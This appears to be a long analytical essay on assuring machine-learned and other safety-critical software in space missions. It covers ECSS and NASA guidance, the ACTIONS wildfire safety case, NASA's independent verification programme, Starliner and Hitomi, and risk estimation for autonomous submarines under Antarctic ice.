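In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) explain that existing methods for software safety assume that developers break requirements down to the level of code, that people can understand the resulting program, and that test coverage shows whether there has been enough testing. None of these assumptions holds for a trained network. For example, nobody can link the requirement "do not mistake a salt lake for cloud" to particular weights, because a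 single weight can affect the answers for many kinds of pictures.

The usual evidence is still useful for the ordinary code that loads the pictures, runs the multiplications and passes on the answers. ECSS therefore recommends following the existing software standards and leaving out only what cannot be done for a learned model.

NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, topic 8.25 in the agency's software engineering handbook, likewise holds learned models to all of NASA's software requirements. In place of code coverage, NASA expects teams to show that each component of a network affects the output. This check would reveal components that do nothing, but it would miss one that makes the network mistake shadows for craters, because that component also affects the output.

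### Criticality categories

European projects decide how much evidence software needs by giving it a *criticality category* from A, the highest, to D. The category depends on the worst effect of a failure and on whether there is a *compensating provision*, which is hardware, other software or an operator procedure that prevents the harm.

| Worst effect of a failure | No compensating provision | With a compensating provision |
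|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of life | A | B |
| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C |
| Major degradation of the mission | C | D |
| Minor degradation of the mission | D | D |

If the compensating provision is itself software, it gets the category the model would have had without that provision. For example, a crash of the lunar lander that uses a model to estimate its height would probably count as critical under ECSS, so the model alone would be in category B. Adding a conventional software backup lowers the model to category C but puts the backup in B. The team still has to produce the stricter evidence, but for software it knows how to verify.

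If the lander carried people, a crash would be catastrophic. The model would then be in category A without a backup and category B with one. If the backup were software, it would itself be in category A. The ECSS machine learning handbook does not cover category A, so it offers no way to use a learned model as that backup.

A procedure can compensate for a fault only if operators have time to carry it out. They do during a rover's overnight stop but not during a landing on Mars. A cloud detector that could discard nearly every good picture for months would be in category C, because that loss would be a major degradation of the mission. If operators regularly checked a random sample of the rejected pictures, they could catch the fault early, and the project could argue for category D.

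### What the European handbook recommends

A working group led by Airbus, with members from ESA, the French and German space agencies and several companies, wrote the handbook that ECSS published in November 2024. The handbook recommends, but does not require, ways to select and check data, test a model, analyse its possible failures and build a safety cage.

The data must represent the conditions in which the model will work, and the test data must be independent of the training data. The handbook's rule of thumb for classifiers uses the F1 score, as SpIRIT's team did. Developers should aim for more than 0.9 and reject any model below 0.8, although the right level depends heavily on the use. This rule can mislead when one class is much more common than the other. For example, a program that always answered "cloudy" would have passed on SpIRIT's test pictures.

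ECSS also suggests flipping bits in the weights to simulate radiation, though this does not cover faults in the chip's multipliers. If developers shrink a model to fit the flight computer, they can repeat all the tests on the smaller version and then test it again on the flight hardware. The handbook cautions that mathematical proofs become difficult for any nontrivial model, and it recommends confirming their conclusions with ordinary test cases.

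The handbook's minimum for the complete system is a *failure modes and effects analysis*, the same list of possible failures and their effects from which engineers design a safety cage. For the lander's height estimate, some of the rows might look like this:

| Type of failure | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No output | The program hangs | The engine gets no signal to fire |
| Wrong output | The estimate is 300 metres too high | The engine fires too late |
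| Wrong timing | The estimate arrives 2 seconds late, at a speed of 50 metres per second | The lander is 100 metres lower than the estimate |
| Too little input | Half of the lidar readings are missing | The estimate may be far off |
| Wrong data type | The program reads an unsigned 16-bit number as a signed one | A height of 40,000 metres becomes −25,536 |

The team should then consider a countermeasure for every failure with a critical or catastrophic effect. The analysis works well for timing and data errors, but it groups every mistake the model may have learned under "wrong output". The table shows that such a mistake could destroy the lander, but not which kinds of ground would cause the mistake.

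An extended version of the analysis also rates how likely each failure is. For a mistake the model has learned, that rating has to come from tests, with the problems of too few trials and unrepresentative data.

### The European standard in preparation

ECSS (2025) revised its general software standard in April 2025. It applies to all software in a space system, though each project adapts it. The standard specifically for machine learning, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, is not yet binding. In October 2025, ECSS (2025) listed it among new documents "in production or planned". In July 2026, the newest entry in ECSS's list of published standards was from November 2025, so the machine learning standard had not yet been published.

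Under a 2025 contract, ESA is funding a project with the company KP Labs and Airbus to develop a plan and a software framework for verifying learned models. The partners will try both on anomaly detection in satellite telemetry, camera-based navigation and Earth observation. They see the project as a step towards extending the handbook and setting an industry-wide standard.

Some engineers have proposed their own rules in the meantime. In *Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain*, Petrucci (2025), of the satellite maker Thales Alenia Space, suggests basic tests and documentation for category C models. Category B would add dataset checks and an independent assessment of the model, and category A would require formal verification, redundancy and continuous monitoring. The scale is sensible, but it would currently keep image networks out of category A, because nobody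 can write the specification needed to formally verify them.

### NASA's two statements

NASA recommends that projects use AI only where safety does not depend on it, unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls. Topic 8.25 adds that "No provable means yet exists" to certify learned models for safety-critical roles, and that projects must keep human oversight and independent verification. The same page also says projects can use AI as safety-critical code if they prepare and vet a plan for developing, training and testing it.

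These statements are compatible if certification and approval are different. To certify learned models for critical roles, NASA would need a general method for showing that a model is safe enough, and it has none. An authority can still approve one model for one use after weighing the evidence and accepting the remaining risk. The project has to explain why it needs AI in that role and whether anything else will check the AI's actions. A model inside a well-tested safety cage is therefore much easier to approve than one that fires an engine directly.

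This reading leaves a lot to the authority's judgement, since the page does not state how much evidence would be enough. The page also doesn't explain how to keep human oversight when humans cannot act in time, as in the last minutes of a landing.

Much of the page suits software on a server better than software on a spacecraft. NASA expects projects to monitor a model in use, look for drift in its inputs, set criteria for retraining and be able to roll back to an earlier version. It also expects them to require approval for actions by AI agents and to measure how often people override the system. These measures are reasonable for a satellite that passes over a ground station several times a day, but each approval for Voyager 1 would take almost two days to request and receive.

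A distant spacecraft can do part of this work itself. It can count unusual inputs and report the count in a few bytes a day, or return to the old weights when a set limit is exceeded. It can also decline to answer when the model's confidence is low, which NASA recommends. Retraining is harder because it needs new labels, and a person usually has to see at least some of the data to provide them.

Most onboard models don't learn after deployment because their developers freeze the weights, although NASA's *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems*, a short article from the agency's safety office, describes AI systems as continuing to learn. A frozen model is easier to assure in one respect, since the tested version is the one that flies, but it cannot adapt if conditions change.

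### From hazard to evidence in one safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The most complete public example for an onboard model is Hawkins and colleagues' case for ACTIONS, a planned system of eight small satellites that would detect wildfires. The satellites had not flown when the case was published in 2023.

Each satellite would photograph the ground, and a neural network on board would mark the pixels that show fire. The satellite would then send a text message of about 5 kilobytes with the time and place before sending the pictures, which are about 20 megabytes each. Over a 10-megabit-per-second link, 30 alerts would take 0.12 seconds to send, while 30 pictures would fill an eight-minute contact.

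The team followed AMLAS, a method that several of its members had helped develop. The method's six stages cover the scope of the argument, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers break a broad claim, such as "the model is safe enough for this use", into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence. Petrucci notes that AMLAS does not fully match ECSS's reviews, so a European mission would have to adapt it.

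The team identified two hazards. Firefighters might miss a fire, or they might respond to a false alarm and be unavailable for a real fire. To control these hazards, the system had to report fires within three hours, place them within 200 metres and find 95 percent of the active fires in its images. It also had to raise no more false alarms than FIRMS, NASA's existing fire-alert service, which averages 52 a month.

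The three-hour limit depends mainly on orbits and radio contacts, so the team did not apply it to the model. They converted the 200-metre limit to six pixels, which is 180 metres at 30 metres per pixel. The model also had to meet its requirements on every type of land in scope, including cities, and across different seasons, cloud conditions and fire sizes.

The limit on false alarms is too generous. The team allowed the new system 52 false alarms in Oregon alone, the same number FIRMS had among about 5,000 detections across the whole United States. A fairer limit would have been FIRMS's false alarm rate, about 1 percent of detections.

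The team also required the data to resemble the satellite's own pictures, cover the conditions in scope, have accurate labels and include enough examples of each condition. The American satellite Landsat 8 took most of the pictures over South America in 2018. A set of rules had labelled the fires automatically, and the team knew it might have mislabelled intense heat in cities as fire.

Landsat's pixels cover 30 metres, while the planned camera could resolve details down to 10 metres. Du and colleagues found with cloud pictures that a change in pixel size can ruin a model's accuracy, so the model needed to be tested with the new camera.

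In development tests on 1,000 small pictures, the chosen model missed eight fires and raised no false alarms. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that it found 99.2 percent of visible fires, but they divided the misses by the total number of pictures. If some pictures had no fire, the model found a smaller share of the fires.

The count of false alarms depends on a threshold too. The team counted one only if the overlap between the model's fire-free area and the true one fell below 99 percent. In a fire-free picture of 48 by 48 pixels, the model could wrongly mark

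$$0.01 \times 48^2 \approx 23 \text{ pixels}$$

as burning without a false alarm on the record. That is about two hectares, although a real fire of a single pixel would be large enough to be in scope.

People from another organisation then chose new pictures from places such as New Zealand, Tokyo and the Canadian prairie. They looked for difficult cases and did not tell the developers which pictures contained fires. The model failed on every picture of a city, with many false detections. The mislabelled city heat in the training data may be the reason, though the team did not establish this. The model also failed on one other picture, where it put the fire in the wrong place for unknown reasons.

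Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the model is unsuitable for cities and that the safety case must record this limit. That is the right response, but it means the model failed the original requirement to work on all the listed types of land. A satellite over Oregon would also need a way to exclude the state's cities.

**Deployment tests.** The team had no satellite in orbit, so it ran the model on copies of the flight hardware, using Landsat images of Oregon. It could not check the results against FIRMS data because the FIRMS satellites had passed at different times, so it inspected the 921 detections by eye. It counted errors in three ways, depending on how it treated doubtful cases. There were no errors in the most lenient count, 4 missed fires and 27 false alarms in the moderate count, and 7 missed fires and 96 false alarms in the strictest.

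The model therefore met the 95 percent requirement even on the strictest count. That count found 96 false alarms, 85 percent above the limit of 52, yet Hawkins and colleagues describe the limit as "marginally missed." The limit is also monthly, but they compared it with a count from simulated passes. At FIRMS's rate, 921 detections would include about 10 false ones, and even the moderate count is nearly three times that.

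### A robotic arm and its operators

*Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics* (Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent safety argument, for AI on the ground that monitors telemetry from a robotic arm used in human spaceflight. Operators and ordinary if-then rules continue to check the same data, so the AI only has to make the operation safer than it would be with those checks alone. This is easier to argue than the safety of a model that works alone, but the argument could still fail if operators began to rely on the AI and checked the data less carefully.

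*AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* (Casey, Naik and colleagues, 2025), a paper for a 2026 safety conference, explains how the team handles this risk by attaching *defeaters* to its claims. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false. For example, the team might claim that the AI helps operators notice faults, and a defeater would be that frequent false alarms have made operators stop paying attention. The team must then find evidence against the defeater or change the design. It builds the argument while it develops the system, so doubts can still lead to changes in the product.

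The early tests gave reasons for doubt. In one, the team took normal telemetry that the AI had classified correctly and shifted it by one second, which should not have changed the result. Even the best models failed 30 of 150 such tests. In another series, they passed about 97 percent of nearly 4,000 test cases but recognised only half of the normal ones as normal, so almost all the cases must have contained anomalies. In use, most telemetry is normal, and a detector like this would give operators a very large number of false alarms. Some of the defeaters, including one about human factors, still had no answer in September 2025.

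### Can a safety case record confidence without earning it?

A system's developers usually write its safety case. They choose the claims and evidence, and often decide what counts as a pass. A team that already believes in its model can write a long, orderly argument that mostly restates that belief. The wildfire case shows signs of this. The wildfire paper calls its safety case compelling, although the model failed on every city image, had never processed an image from its own camera, and exceeded a generous limit on false alarms by 85 percent.

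Hawkins and colleagues say an explicit argument is easier for others to understand and criticise, and their own case supports this. Readers can object to the limit of 52 because the team wrote down where it came from, and they can recalculate the false alarms from the published threshold and three counts. If the team had reported only that its model found 99.2 percent of fires, readers could not have seen these problems. Defeaters also help because they make developers write down objections they might prefer to leave out.

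This is a good reason to write safety cases, but not to trust one just because it exists. Writing down a defeater has no effect if the mission can launch before anyone has answered it. Teams should set the limits and the rules for counting errors before they see the results, and someone outside the team should be able to reject the argument.

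## What does independent verification add?

Developers tend to overlook faults in their own work, and a safety case they write themselves has the same weakness. NASA therefore has a separate group check the software of its most important missions, a practice it calls *independent verification and validation* (IV&V). The group finds real defects, although it is hard to say how many the developers would have found anyway. Its methods were developed for hand-written code, so they only partly suit a learned model.

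### From Challenger to West Virginia

NASA set up the programme in response to recommendations from the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014). In 1988 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, learned that the company that wrote the Shuttle's software had also verified and validated it. The council recommended giving that work to organisations outside the Shuttle programme.

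A separate contractor took on the work, but the Shuttle's managers soon made plans to end it by October 1992. It cost $3.2 million a year, out of about $100 million for Shuttle software, and the managers argued that the reduction in risk was not worth the money. NASA kept the contractor after a new National Research Council committee reviewed the plan and concluded that the Shuttle's software process was inadequate without independent checking.

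During the review, in May 1992, the shuttle Endeavour nearly had to abandon the rescue of a satellite because the routine that calculated its rendezvous firings failed to converge on an answer. The routine stored position and velocity in double precision (about 16 significant digits) but stored the limits on the calculation in single precision (about seven). Rounding a limit that coarsely can make a program reject a good value. The crew could continue only because people on the ground worked out a suitable value and sent it to the shuttle. The National Research Council traced the problem to errors in the requirements. The developers' inspections seldom questioned requirements because they mainly checked whether the software matched its description.

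Congress had meanwhile ordered NASA to give West Virginia University $10 million for an IV&V facility. NASA dates its IV&V programme from 1993, and the building in Fairmont was finished in 1994.

### Three kinds of independence

NASA's *8.06*, a page in the agency's software handbook, sets out three conditions for independence:

- **Technical independence** means that the reviewers did not help develop the system. They are less likely to share its developers' assumptions, such as that a lander will always arrive in good light.
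- **Managerial independence** means that the reviewers belong to a different organisation and decide for themselves what to examine, how and when. This prevents a project from steering them away from its weakest part or holding back their findings.
- **Financial independence** means that somebody outside the development organisation controls the review budget, so a project cannot punish an unwelcome finding by cutting the money.

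In 1993 the National Research Council found that the Shuttle's reviewers had good technical independence but little managerial or financial independence. A Shuttle board controlled which functions they could investigate, and the Shuttle office set their budget. The committee wanted them to look at some functions classed as non-critical too, because the faulty rendezvous routine had been classed that way.

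Independence is also weak when a contractor hires the reviewers who check its work, which NASA sometimes allows. NASA can appoint a surveillance team to oversee the arrangement, but this team normally does no technical analysis. NASA also warns that the contractor may exclude the team from meetings or withhold documents unless the contract guarantees access.

Whitman and Starn explain in *Adaptive Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Reduces Risk of Software Impacting Safety* that NASA's own programme belongs administratively to Goddard Space Flight Center, although NASA's safety office directs its work. Goddard also builds spacecraft, so when the reviewers check one of its missions, their managerial independence depends on the safety office.

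### Which missions get it

NASA's *SWE-141* requires independent verification for three groups of projects:

- human spaceflight, projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime, and those that carry significant radioactive material;
- projects that cost between $250 million and $1 billion, or cheaper ones with high priority, if their payload is also in one of the two classes with the least tolerance for risk;
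- any other project that the head of one of NASA's mission directorates selects.

According to NASA's *SWE-223*, only the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance can approve an exception, after a board advises on it. This keeps the decision away from managers who are short of money or time.

Qualifying for independent verification has not guaranteed that a project receives it. In fiscal year 2014, NASA identified 17 projects that needed it but could pay for only 13. Under the current rule, a project left without this funding must pay for the verification itself or obtain a waiver. Reviewers are less financially independent when the project they are reviewing pays them.

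In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the IV&V programme's budget from $43.3 million in 2024 to $13.8 million in 2026, according to Beard's *NASA responds to questions about budget cut for Fairmont IV&V facility*. NASA planned to use most of the remaining money for missions to the Moon and Mars, so reviews of other science missions would probably have suffered most. In January 2026 Congress approved $24.4 billion for NASA and rejected almost all the proposed cuts to the agency, according to Aerospace America. That total does not show how much the IV&V programme will receive, and the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026) notes that NASA had not released its spending plan for the year by 20 April. The White House has proposed another large cut to NASA for 2027, but the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies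 Report* keeps the agency's funding unchanged.

About 3,900 NASA employees applied to leave in two rounds of a resignation programme in 2025, according to Michigan Public (2025). In May 2026, however, the agency began moving essential contractor work into the civil service, and Goddard started with the Fairmont facility, according to a memo in NASA Watch's *NASA Wallops/ NASA IV&V* (2026). NASA (2026) reports that the facility hired 51 civil servants that summer. In 2014 it had 44 civil servants and 224 contractors. But at least some of the new employees had already worked there as contractors, so the hiring may have made the workforce more stable without making it much larger.

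### From requirements to flight

Reviewers start while the project team is still writing its requirements. They receive concept studies and requirements first, then designs, code, test plans and test results. They negotiate a plan with the project team that covers access to these documents and the work the reviewers will do. The reviewers can't check everything, because the development team may be a hundred times as large as theirs.

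Whitman and Starn describe how about a hundred reviewers divide their time on Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. They give each function of a spacecraft three scores from 1 to 5: how bad a failure would be, how much the function depends on software, and how likely the software is to contain defects. The first two scores determine how much confidence the function needs. The third determines how much confidence the developers' own work deserves. The difference is the reviewers' job:

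$$\text{required} = \text{target} - \text{inherent}$$

If a docking function needs a confidence of 0.9 and the developers' work provides 0.6, the reviewers have to supply the other 0.3. They might read code, check test results or run their own tests, and more rigorous methods add more confidence. They review their priorities every three months.

These numbers are useful for dividing up work, but they are easy to misread. Confidence here measures how much of the possible checking the reviewers have done, and Whitman and Starn warn that it is not a success rate. A risk chart can therefore turn from red to green without any change in the software.

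For each function, the reviewers write down a claim they hope to support, such as that the thermal system will keep a runaway heater from damaging instruments. They then split this claim in two. The design should include a thermostat or keep temperatures below harmful levels, and the tests should show that the system detects the fault and recovers.

Independent reviewers also test software themselves. Their simulator, ARRISTOTLE, runs the flight software of the Artemis rocket and its Orion capsule together with the launch site's software. Reviewers can pause it, inject faults and see how the systems react to each other. These tests are expensive, so reviewers focus on failures that cross from one system to another, which the separate development teams are most likely to miss.

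When reviewers find a defect, they write an issue report, and the most serious reports get an extra internal review before they go to the project. NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the programme's technical framework, requires reviewers to track each issue until it is closed. At major reviews they recommend whether the project should proceed, but the project's managers decide, and the framework gives the reviewers no power to stop a launch. Their influence comes from recording objections where senior officials will see them. This makes a known defect harder to overlook before launch, although managers can still choose to fly with it.

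### What the checks are worth

The programme's published results are mostly counts. In fiscal year 2022, the programme closed 26 high-priority risks that affected 15 projects, according to NASA's *Economic Output, Education, and More*. In less than a year, one engineer, Fletcher Newell, found more than 70 issues with clear mission consequences in the planned lunar station Gateway and the spacecraft Space Reactor-1 Freedom. These counts don't measure how many of the same problems the developers found or would have found later.

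A project could estimate this by comparing two separate lists. Suppose that the developers find 40 defects and the reviewers find 30, of which 24 are on both lists. The reviewers have found 24 of the developers' 40, or 60 percent. If they find 60 percent of all defects, the total is about

$$\frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50$$

Together the teams have found 46 defects, including six that the developers missed, so about four remain. If some defects are hard for both teams to find, more than four remain. Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem for programs written by separate teams, and it gets worse when both teams use the same tests.

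Reviewers can add most by looking at rare conditions. The National Research Council cites a NASA-sponsored study of Shuttle software in which these conditions were the leading cause of problems late in testing. Handling them better earlier could have prevented more than half of all failures and more than two thirds of the most severe ones. The developers had paid little attention to them in their inspections.

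The cost is easier to measure. In 2014 the programme received $39.1 million for 13 projects, or about $3 million each. At that rate, six years of review would cost $18 million. For a $1 billion mission, the review would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of losing the spacecraft by 1.8 percentage points. That seems achievable for a complex mission, but the published counts are not enough to confirm it.

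NASA's independent verification programme spent a third of its 2013 budget on facilities and operations rather than on reviews. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that NASA had paid $993,000 in 2010 to replace the roof of a building it did not own, and that it could save up to $9.7 million over four years. The audit supported how NASA chose projects for review but did not measure how many failures the reviews prevented.

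NASA's handbook lists the Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander, both lost in 1999, among missions that rigorous independent checks could have saved. This is plausible for the orbiter, which failed because of a mix-up of units. But NASA's independent verification programme was already six years old by then, and independent reviewers help only if they examine the right software. They can also overlook requirements. In 2021 the programme changed its framework because its reviewers had focused on requirements that projects tested and had missed some that projects checked by analysis, demonstration or inspection.

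### Starliner's clock

Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first orbital flight, without a crew, on 20 December 2019 and was supposed to dock with the International Space Station. The capsule had read the mission time from its rocket too early in the countdown, so its clock was 11 hours wrong. After it separated from the rocket, its software behaved as if it were later in the mission. It wasted fuel on small thruster firings and missed the burn that should have put it into orbit. Controllers got the capsule into a safe orbit, but it could no longer reach the station.

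Engineers then looked for other errors and found one that could have made the discarded service module hit the crew capsule before re-entry. They sent up a correction, and Starliner landed safely on 22 December.

Boeing had tested the flight in segments. Its launch test ended when the capsule separated from the rocket, just before the clock error would have become visible. NASA officials later acknowledged that the agency had not overseen Boeing's software closely enough, and a joint review produced 80 recommendations.

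Public accounts of the flight cover Boeing's tests and NASA's oversight in much more detail than what independent reviewers examined, so the flight is weak evidence about how well independent verification works. It does show how two tests can each look reasonable and together still miss a fault. NASA's framework requires reviewers to judge whether the planned tests and simulators are complete enough, and a reviewer who did so here should have asked for one test that ran through the separation. NASA's IV&V programme worked on the repeat flight, which reached the station in May 2022.

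### When behaviour lies in data

A learned model's weights are data, and so are the settings that determine when a conventional program fires a thruster. A wrong number in this data can be as destructive as a wrong instruction in code. Japan's space agency, JAXA, lost its X-ray satellite Hitomi this way in March 2016. The control system wrongly calculated that the satellite was rotating and set it spinning. The thrusters should then have stopped the spin, but operators had uploaded wrong thruster settings a few weeks earlier without checking them properly. The thrusters made the satellite spin faster until parts of it broke off.

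JAXA also uses independent verification, but a review of Hitomi's code before launch could not have found settings that did not exist yet. New weights for an onboard model raise the same problem. On paper, NASA's rules cover them, because its framework counts any data that directly affects a program's behaviour as software and requires reviewers to verify the project's acceptance tests for data sent up after launch.

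The difficulty is knowing what to check. In *Adaptive IV&V for Increasingly Complex Software Systems*, Deadrick, who directs NASA's IV&V programme, notes that data is harder to read than code and that projects may test it less thoroughly in complete simulated flights. Responsibility can also fall between the systems engineers who own the data and the software engineers who own the code. Deadrick describes a tool that reads data files and checks them against set limits. This would suit a table of thruster settings. In a neural network, it could find a weight that is not a valid number, but it could not detect that a network with valid weights misclassifies shadows as craters. Deadrick also says that the state of practice for verifying machine learning is still unclear. The programme's facility has been building up experience, and Newell worked there as an intern on AI safety and the safety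 of vision-based landing navigation.

**Separate test data** is the most important thing a reviewer of a learned model needs. Suppose that a landing model fails on 1 percent of pictures in ordinary light and 40 percent of those with long shadows, and that the developers' pictures contain no long shadows. If one landing in ten has long shadows, the true failure rate is 4.9 percent, but a reviewer who repeats the developers' tests will measure 1 percent. This can happen even if the reviewer is independent in all three of NASA's senses, because the pictures still come from the developers. The model would fail on about 12 of 30 new pictures with long shadows, which would reveal the problem. New pictures from outside testers exposed the ACTIONS wildfire detector's failures in cities in the same way. The reviewers should also label the new pictures themselves, since the developers' labelling rules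 may contain the same mistakes as the model.

**A separate simulator** matters for the same reason. If the developers' simulator draws every crater with soft edges, a thousand more landings in it will not show how the model handles sharp ones. ARRISTOTLE is a good precedent, but it was built to run flight software and exchange commands. Testing a landing camera would require a second program for drawing terrain, preferably one that shares no terrain models or lighting formulas with the developers' program.

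The training record should show where the data came from, who labelled it, and how many versions of the model the developers tried. The number of versions is easy to overlook. If a team trains 20 versions, each truly 90 percent accurate, and tests them on the same 100 pictures, the best will typically score about 95 percent by luck, assuming their mistakes are independent. A reviewer who sees only that score would think the model makes half as many mistakes as it does. The simplest protection is for the reviewers to keep a set of pictures to themselves and use it once, on the final version.

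European projects have a similar practice, *independent software verification and validation*. European standards generally call for it in the two highest criticality categories, A and B, and usually call for an outside company to do it. Europe therefore selects software for independent checking by the harm it could do, while NASA selects mainly by the cost and importance of the mission. The European approach suits learned models better, because a risky model on a modest satellite can still qualify. But if a project adds a conventional backup and the model drops to category C, the independent check applies to the backup and may not cover the model. Petrucci's proposed rules for learned models would also set the cutoff at category B.

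### Cheap satellites fly the new models

Most learned models have flown on cheap missions, but independent review goes to the most expensive ones. SpIRIT, InnoCube and Phi-Sat-1 were all small satellites that would fall well below NASA's cost thresholds. A directorate head could still select a small NASA project for review, but the money would have to come from a programme that has sometimes been unable to cover all the projects that qualify.

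A $3 million annual review makes no sense for a single cheap nanosatellite whose worst likely failure is a bad cloud mask. But engineers will use these flights as evidence when they propose learned models for larger missions, and independent reviewers will have checked little of that evidence. An outside reviewer of SpIRIT's update, for example, might have asked why training on ten clear pictures made the model label images cloudy more often.

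A far smaller review would solve much of this problem. Another university could keep a few hundred labelled pictures secret, test the final model on them and publish the result alongside the developers' own. This might take a week or two and would provide the kind of independence that matters most for a learned model.

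## How are machines assured under ice, in the deep sea and inside the body?

Some machines on Earth are almost as hard to reach as a satellite. A robot submarine under an Antarctic ice shelf can neither surface nor use radio, and replacing a faulty heart implant takes surgery. Two practices used for such machines would also suit onboard models. The owner of a submarine can decide before a mission how much risk of losing it to accept, and the maker of a medical device can get approval for specific updates before the device goes on sale.

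### The loss of Autosub2

In 2005 Britain's National Oceanography Centre lost its submarine Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen, a floating ice shelf in Antarctica. Fazackerley (2005), in *The ice pack may shut the door in our face*, reported that the submarine cost £1.5 million and disappeared on its second dive beneath the ice, which was about 200 metres thick.

Nobody could recover the wreck of Autosub2, so the board of inquiry had to estimate what had happened. The board thought a loss of power and an abort command were equally likely (Strutt, 2006, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*). It estimated a 52 percent chance that the fault came from manufacture or assembly, 25 percent from maintenance and 14 percent from design. The board found the team's engineering sound but called the team's lack of a formal risk assessment procedure a major management weakness.

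An underwater vehicle's abort response is normally a safety feature. The vehicle floats to the surface, often after dropping a weight, and waits there for a ship. Under an ice shelf, the same response traps it against the ice.

In open water, operators can often recover from a serious fault. The National Oceanography Centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3* describes how a later submarine, Autosub3, went missing in the Celtic Sea. A faulty navigation sensor had sent it the wrong way, and it hit the seabed and got tangled in a discarded fishing net. The team estimated its position from its emergency beacon, and a ship collected it a few weeks later. Engineers could then examine the sensor and repair the vehicle.

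### How Autosub3's team estimated its risk

*Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) describes the formal method the centre adopted before sending Autosub3 under Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica in 2009. The centre's director, representing the vehicle's owner, set an acceptable probability of losing it. The lead scientist listed the missions, and the engineers estimated their risk. If the estimate was above the director's limit, the team had to reduce the risk or drop some missions.

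The estimate started from Autosub3's fault history. The vehicle had 67 faults in 42 missions covering about 2,184 kilometres, or about one every 33 kilometres. All the missions were in open water and the vehicle survived them, so counting past losses would have given no useful estimate for a mission under ice.

The team therefore asked eight outside experts how likely each of 63 faults would be to cause a loss in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. The centre's own experts judged the later faults. They gave one fault from June 2008 a 0.1 percent chance of causing a loss in open water, 5 percent under sea ice and 67 percent under an ice shelf.

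The outside experts' average estimates for faults under an ice shelf ranged from 7 to 39 percent. The team sorted the experts into optimists and pessimists and calculated the risk separately for each group.

It then turned the judgements into a survival curve, which gives the probability that the vehicle is still safe after travelling a distance $r$:

$$S(r) = \prod_{r_i < r}\left(1 - \frac{P(e_i)}{n_i}\right)$$

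Here $r_i$ is the distance at which fault $i$ occurred, $P(e_i)$ is the experts' probability that it would cause a loss, and $n_i$ is the number of records in the history that reach at least that far. If 40 records reach the distance of a fault that the experts rated at 0.5, the fault multiplies the survival probability by $1 - 0.5/40$, or 0.9875. *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010) also derives confidence limits for the curve.

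On the optimists' curve, the probability of survival under an ice shelf fell by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 kilometres but only 2 more in the next 70. Many faults showed up early, so the team could lower the risk by watching the vehicle over a first stretch where they could still recover it. Brito and Griffiths call this stretch the monitoring distance.

The director accepted a 10 percent chance of loss for the smallest set of missions and up to 23 percent for the most ambitious. The first estimates for the smallest set were 26 percent from the optimists' judgements and 56 percent from the pessimists'. The team redesigned an actuator that had failed on one mission, removed that mission's faults from the history, and added monitoring distances of 28 to 48 kilometres. It also assumed that ten upcoming short missions would have no faults. Together, these steps brought the estimates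 within the director's limits.

The limit led to a safer plan, but two of the steps changed the estimate without adding evidence from the sea. A redesigned part may have new faults, and the ten clean missions had not happened yet. Brito and Griffiths do not say whether the monitoring distances were long enough to satisfy the pessimists.

### The decision after a collision

Autosub3 completed three missions that each went 30 kilometres under the glacier and back. On the fourth, its collision avoidance failed 55 kilometres in and it struck the ice, but it got out. The centre's experts judged that this fault had a 58 percent chance of causing a loss. The vehicle had also helped reveal a seabed ridge about 300 metres high, and the scientists wanted two more missions to study it.

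The team added the new faults to the history and fitted a smooth curve, called a Weibull curve, with distance $x$ in kilometres:

$$S(x) = e^{-(x/3055)^{0.5716}}$$

Suppose that a mission is 100 kilometres long and that the team monitors the first 48. The curve gives survival probabilities of 0.911 at 48 kilometres and 0.868 at 100. If the vehicle is still healthy after the monitored stretch, the chance of losing it on the rest is

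$$1 - \frac{S(100)}{S(48)} = 1 - \frac{0.868}{0.911} \approx 0.047$$

Two such missions carry a risk of $1 - 0.953^2$, or about 9 percent. These results match the published figures of about 5 and 9 percent.

However, Brito and Griffiths describe the 100 kilometres as distance under the ice shelf. If the monitored 48 kilometres come before that, the vehicle has to last 148 kilometres in all, and the same curve gives a risk of 8 percent for one mission and 15 percent for two. The missions were 157 and 167 kilometres long, so the higher figures are probably more accurate. The director might have approved the missions anyway, having accepted a 20 percent risk for the full set of missions originally planned in ice-free water.

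After a short test dive, Autosub3 completed both missions. The campaign's six missions under the glacier do little to confirm the estimates. By the zero-failure bound, a vehicle with a 39 percent risk of loss per mission would still have a 5 percent chance of surviving all six.

### Ran, and navigation since

In early 2024 the University of Gothenburg lost its submarine Ran under the Dotson Ice Shelf. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, the research programme using the submarine, reports that Ran did not appear at its meeting point after the last planned mission of the voyage. Searches with acoustic equipment, a helicopter and drones found nothing.

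Ran's team had built up its missions in stages, starting outside the ice and near the seabed and using what it learned from each dive to plan the next. Ran had also worked under the same ice shelf in 2022, travelling more than 1,000 kilometres in 27 days, according to the University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*. That was good evidence that the vehicle could do the job, but it could not rule out a rare fault or an encounter with unfamiliar ice.

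The insurers would pay only what the old vehicle was still worth, which was less than the price of a new one. A donation helped the University of Gothenburg order a replacement, Ran II, according to the university's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*. Ran II will have better navigation and more robust decision support for emergencies, and delivery is planned for the winter of 2026/27.

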